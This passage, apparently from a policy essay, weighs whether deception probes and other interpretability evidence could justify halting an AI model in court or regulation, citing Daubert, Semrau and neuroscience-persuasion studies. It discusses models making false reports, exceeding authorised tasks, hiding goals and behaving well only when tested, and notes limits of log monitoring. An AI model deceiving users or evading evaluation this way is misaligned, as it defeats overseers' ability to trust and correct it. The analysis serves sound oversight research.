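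Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so these terms could still change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a jailbreak, but if assessors found a hidden goal, the public might go on using the model for months before the developer had a fix.

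So far, the evidence that has changed decisions has mostly been about how models behave, and companies have made some of the largest decisions themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. A developer can act on such results without first agreeing with anyone on what they mean, but a regulator has to defend its interpretation against the developer's.

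### The incentive not to look

Judging by the invented figures from the cost calculation, a company might strongly prefer not to examine its own models. The better of the two imagined tests flagged 194 models in 10,000. If every flag led to a permanent halt costing 2 billion dollars, a developer would expect to lose about 39 million dollars by running the test. If a flag led only to a 60-day suspension costing 0.2 billion, the expected loss would be about 4 million.

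California's maximum fine of 1 million dollars per violation is smaller than either figure, so even if the state required the test, a developer that cared only about money might skip it and pay the fine. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the EU's maximum fine is 600 million, which would deter it if it saw more than about a 7% chance of having to pay. The calculation leaves out the developer's own considerable reasons to look, since a hidden goal is much cheaper to find before an accident than after one.

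American chemicals law shows the weakness of requiring companies to report risks without requiring them to look for any. Since the 1970s, companies have had to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty after the agency accused it of withholding what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Its records included evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, which DuPont would not have had if it had never tested anyone's blood.

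A legislature could instead require developers to look inside their models, as Casper and colleagues propose, but the duty would be hard to define. If a statute required only "a deception probe", a company could build one with a threshold so high that it never flagged anything. A duty to let a qualified outside team record activations and run its own probe would be harder to evade, because the developer could not choose the threshold. The developer would also bear little of the cost.

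The other proposal is to protect those who report. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation, and the FAA ordinarily waives the penalty for pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days. The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots can trust NASA more easily because it has no power to punish anyone.

An AI version could waive fines for a developer that promptly reported an internal finding. But most of the $39 million in the calculation comes from the halt, so waiving fines would remove little of the incentive. Officials could also promise that, unless the danger is catastrophic, a developer that reports a finding and hands over the model's activations may keep the model in use while experts test the finding. For the example model, this would benefit both sides.

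### Whether a judge would hear the expert

American courts have been suspicious of lie detectors for a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court in Washington excluded a deception test based on blood pressure because scientists had not generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced that rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which concerned whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Federal judges now consider whether a method has survived testing, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use and whether the relevant field accepts it, with no single factor being decisive.

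Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the general test for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the court, and the opinion must rest on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule's text has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Agencies can generally consider evidence that a court would exclude, and judges apply the rule less strictly when deciding on a preliminary injunction, so it would matter most at a full trial, such as one under Anthropic's draft bill.

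If the Commerce Department called the researchers who had tested the example model to testify, the developer's lawyers would go through the *Daubert* factors one at a time.

A probe has the advantage that anyone with the model's activations can check its predictions. Researchers can test whether it detects lies that a prompt instructed the model to tell, but not yet whether it detects a deceptive goal.

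**Review by other scientists.** Researchers often publish their probes with code so that others can rebuild them, as happened with the Apollo probe. This kind of checking counts for more than a journal's approval, and *Daubert* does not strictly require publication. But nobody outside the team has reviewed the probe for the example model.

The researchers could give the court a false-alarm rate for individual responses, but they have no error rate for the claim that the model as a whole is deceptive.

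**Standards.** No body has published a protocol for training a deception probe or choosing its threshold, so each team decides for itself.

Interpretability researchers widely accept probes as a research tool, but far fewer would accept one as proof of what a model intends. The developer could quote Cooney and colleagues against using it that way.

A judge could admit part of the researchers' testimony and exclude the rest. The researchers could probably testify that steering raised false reports from 0.4% to 11%, because others can repeat that measurement. The judge would probably not let them say that the model has a deceptive goal.

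The nearest precedent on that point is *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their opinions and said that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The developer of the example model would compare the steering strength with the dose given to the mice.

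A proposed Rule 707 would close a gap in these rules by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. Otherwise, an official might try to submit probe scores and call nobody to defend them. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It was not in force in December 2026 and could not take effect before December 2027. The researchers in the imagined trial would testify in person, so Rule 702 would already cover them.

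If the two sides' experts contradict each other, the judge can appoint an independent one, though finding one in so small a field would be hard. EU courts have no equivalent of Rule 702. They admit most evidence and consider the same questions when deciding how much weight it deserves.

### Brain scans as lie detection: *United States v. Semrau*

The closest court case to one about a deception probe involved a human defendant, Lorne Semrau. He was a psychologist who ran companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi, and prosecutors accused him of overcharging public health insurers. He said he had never meant to cheat, and he hired Steven Laken, whose company, Cephos, sold lie detection using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain.

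Laken scanned Semrau while he answered questions about his billing. One scan indicated that he was truthful, and another, on a different part of the charges, indicated that he was lying. Laken attributed the second result to tiredness, scanned him again and reported that he was telling the truth. The trial court did not let the jury hear the scan evidence. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision and Semrau's conviction on three counts of fraud.

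The courts accepted that scientists could test the method and had published studies of it. Laboratory accuracy was high, but nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory, where people have real reasons to lie. Most of the studies used subjects aged 18 to 50, but Semrau was 63. Laken had departed from his own protocol by running the extra scan. He could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only whether he had been truthful overall. Semrau had taken the test without telling the prosecutors, so he could have hidden a bad result.

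Almost all of these objections apply to the example model's probe. Researchers train probes on lies that a prompt has instructed a model to tell, much as Cephos relied on volunteers whom experimenters had asked to lie. Everyday chat responses may be as poor a guide to long agentic sessions as young volunteers were to a 63-year-old man. A team that tried several thresholds and reported the best one would be open to the same objection as Laken was for his extra scan. Laboratory results for brain scans were also less reliable than the headline accuracy suggested. In a study that Laken co-wrote, Kozel and colleagues (2009) correctly identified all nine volunteers who had taken part in a mock sabotage, but only five of the fifteen who had not.

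Probes have three advantages over the scans. Researchers turned up the signal in the example model to see whether it lied more often, which nobody could do with Semrau's brain. A second team can also test an identical copy of the model, which doesn't tire and can answer the same question 10,000 times. And the logs independently record whether each report was true. These advantages only help if the researchers use them, so a probe score presented without the steering result or the log check would deserve the same treatment as Laken's scans.

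The trial court left open the possibility of admitting brain-scan evidence later if the method gained better standards and wider acceptance. A court that excluded probe evidence in 2027 might well do the same.

### Whether internal evidence sways people too easily

People may also find internal evidence more convincing than they should. Psychologists have studied this problem with neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people sound and circular explanations of psychological findings, and added irrelevant sentences about the brain to half of them. People without training and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but experts did not. In the same year, McCabe and Castel found that readers rated the reasoning in short articles more highly when a brain image accompanied the text.

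The result about images did not hold up well. Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten further experiments with nearly 2,000 participants and found that a brain image had little or no effect. The result about words has held up better. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) again found that superfluous neuroscience made explanations more appealing, and adding images did not increase the effect.

If the same holds for AI, the label on a feature is a bigger risk than a colourful diagram of the network. An official who reads that "the deception feature" was active in 300,000 sessions a day has almost accepted that the model is deceptive. A neutral name, such as "direction 12", would make the official wait for evidence of what the feature does. No one appears to have tested this on regulators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

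Biological explanations can sway professional judges too. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state judges a fictional case of a violent offender diagnosed as a psychopath. Judges who also read an expert's account of the biological causes imposed an average sentence of just under 13 years, compared with just under 14 years for the other judges.

Ordinary cross-examination seems able to keep technical evidence from being given too much weight. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) had mock jurors read a criminal trial in which fMRI lie detection indicated that the defendant was lying. The scans produced more guilty verdicts than a polygraph did, but the difference disappeared when the defence questioned their validity in cross-examination. A developer with its own experts could challenge interpretability evidence in the same way. Officials are most likely to be misled when they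 see a finding in private and hear only one side, as with an unexplained export-control letter.

### The case for verifying performance instead

Some researchers think that regulators' decisions should not depend on internal evidence. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, agree that knowing how a model works is useful for safety, but they call it a fallacy to demand that such knowledge decide whether anyone may use the model. Hospitals and licensing boards don't ask for a theory of how a surgeon thinks before letting her operate. They look at her training and results, restrict her to certain procedures, hear complaints and can take away her licence.

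When a bank's model of its possible trading losses fails a check against actual results, risk managers trace the failure to a component, such as an out-of-date series of prices, and repair it. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* points out that large language models do not separate into components that can be traced and repaired in this way.

Konrad and colleagues propose six properties that a use of AI in a sensitive field should have. If any required property is missing, the authority withholds approval, however good the others are. The table applies their scheme to the agentic sessions of the example model.

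| Property | Problem it addresses | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a specific domain | Ability varies between similar tasks | Missing: customers use the sessions for anything |
| Independent checks | A company's own evidence may be incomplete | Possible: logs record what the agent really did |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | Missing: nobody compares reports with logs |
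| Accountability | Someone has to answer for harm | Present: the developer, or the business that built a service on the model |
| A way to complain | Users notice errors that evaluators miss | Weak: users rarely notice a false report |
| Conditions for withdrawal | New evidence should change the decision | Missing: nobody has set a limit on false reports |

Under this scheme, the example model would lose its approval for hospitals and banks even if no one had ever trained a probe. That is stricter than most of the laws described earlier, and the reasons would be much easier to defend in court. The drawback is that somebody must run the scheme, and even medicine, with its long experience of approvals, does so incompletely. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a forward-looking study of their performance after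 release.

They also cite a clinical experiment in which researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal representations 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected it. They conclude that understanding a model does not give control over it. This is a good argument against relying on interpretability to *repair* a model, but a weaker one against using it to justify a halt, which requires only detection. A model that represents a hazard internally but leaves it out of its answers is close to what an investigator of deception is looking for.

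### Models that behave well only when tested

The surgeon comparison depends on performance under examination predicting performance at work, but models can often tell tests from real use. Konrad and colleagues themselves report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, where guessing scores 0.5 and people scored 0.92. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this ability, called evaluation awareness, as one reason not to rely on tests of a finished model. If a model behaved well in every test but planned to behave differently later, only its internals could give any warning.

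A defender of verification would answer that monitoring examines real use, so it does not depend on tests. Whether that is enough depends on how often the bad conduct occurs and whether anyone can undo it. If the example model runs 10 million agentic sessions a day, 0.4% of them contain false reports, and experts compare a random 1% of sessions with the logs, they would find about 400 false reports on the first day.

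Suppose the model does something dangerous in one session in 10 million, or about once a day. The experts would need 100 days on average to find the first case, and by then about 100 would have occurred. Automated monitors that read every log would be faster, provided they detected the conduct. The logs would contain no sign of a trigger that had not yet activated.

Konrad and colleagues accept much of this. They call inspection of a model's internals "plausibly the most direct signal" of deceptive objectives, and they treat it as necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. The disagreement is mainly about whether inspection can provide a reliable signal yet, and the weak results on models trained to conceal something suggest that it cannot. The argument about hidden goals is a strong reason to fund interpretability research and give evaluators access to activations, but it does not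 show that today's probes are reliable enough to replace monitoring a model's conduct.

### What a legible finding would contain

A finding is legible if an official without training in machine learning can understand what the researchers claim, and if the developer's experts can try to refute it. Four components would bring the evidence on the example model close to that standard.

Before running the test, the researchers should write down the probe's threshold, how they will choose sessions, what counts as a false report and which result would prove them wrong. In the log check of 10,000 flagged sessions, a useless probe would yield about 40 false reports. A count of 60 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but more than 99% of the flagged sessions would still contain no false report. The authority should therefore ask for something like 400, ten times the ordinary rate. A written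 plan would also prevent a repeat of Laken's extra scan, because everyone would know how many attempts the researchers had planned.

As controls, the file should include the missing steering test with random directions and a run of the probe on honest sessions that discuss deception. It should also give the rate of false reports in rival models, in case the developer asks why the authority singled it out.

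A second team should replicate the result with its own training examples and its own threshold. Neither the developer nor the first team should pay it, and it should not know which sessions the first probe flagged. If the two teams disagree, the file should contain both results. If officials submitted only the favourable one and a court discovered this, it would probably distrust everything else they submitted.

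The last component is a causal check under realistic conditions. The researchers should weaken the feature, rather than strengthen it as they did to reach the 11% rate, and see whether the model's ordinary false reports become rarer. Because those reports are uncommon, the researchers would need about 12,000 sessions with the feature weakened and another 12,000 without the change to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%. That is a small number for a model with 100 million users, though someone would have to check the reports against the logs.

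If all of this succeeded, the authority could state its case in one sentence, without using the word "deception": when this pattern is active, the model's reports to its users are wrong ten times as often as usual, and weakening the pattern halves the errors. A judge could understand the claim, and the developer could test it on its own servers within weeks.

A hidden goal that has never affected the model's conduct is harder to present in this way, because there are no errors to count. The researchers would have to name the circumstances in which the goal should affect the model's behavior, create them in a test and record what the model does, while suppressing its awareness of being tested as far as they can. If they cannot name any such circumstances, a second team has no prediction to test.
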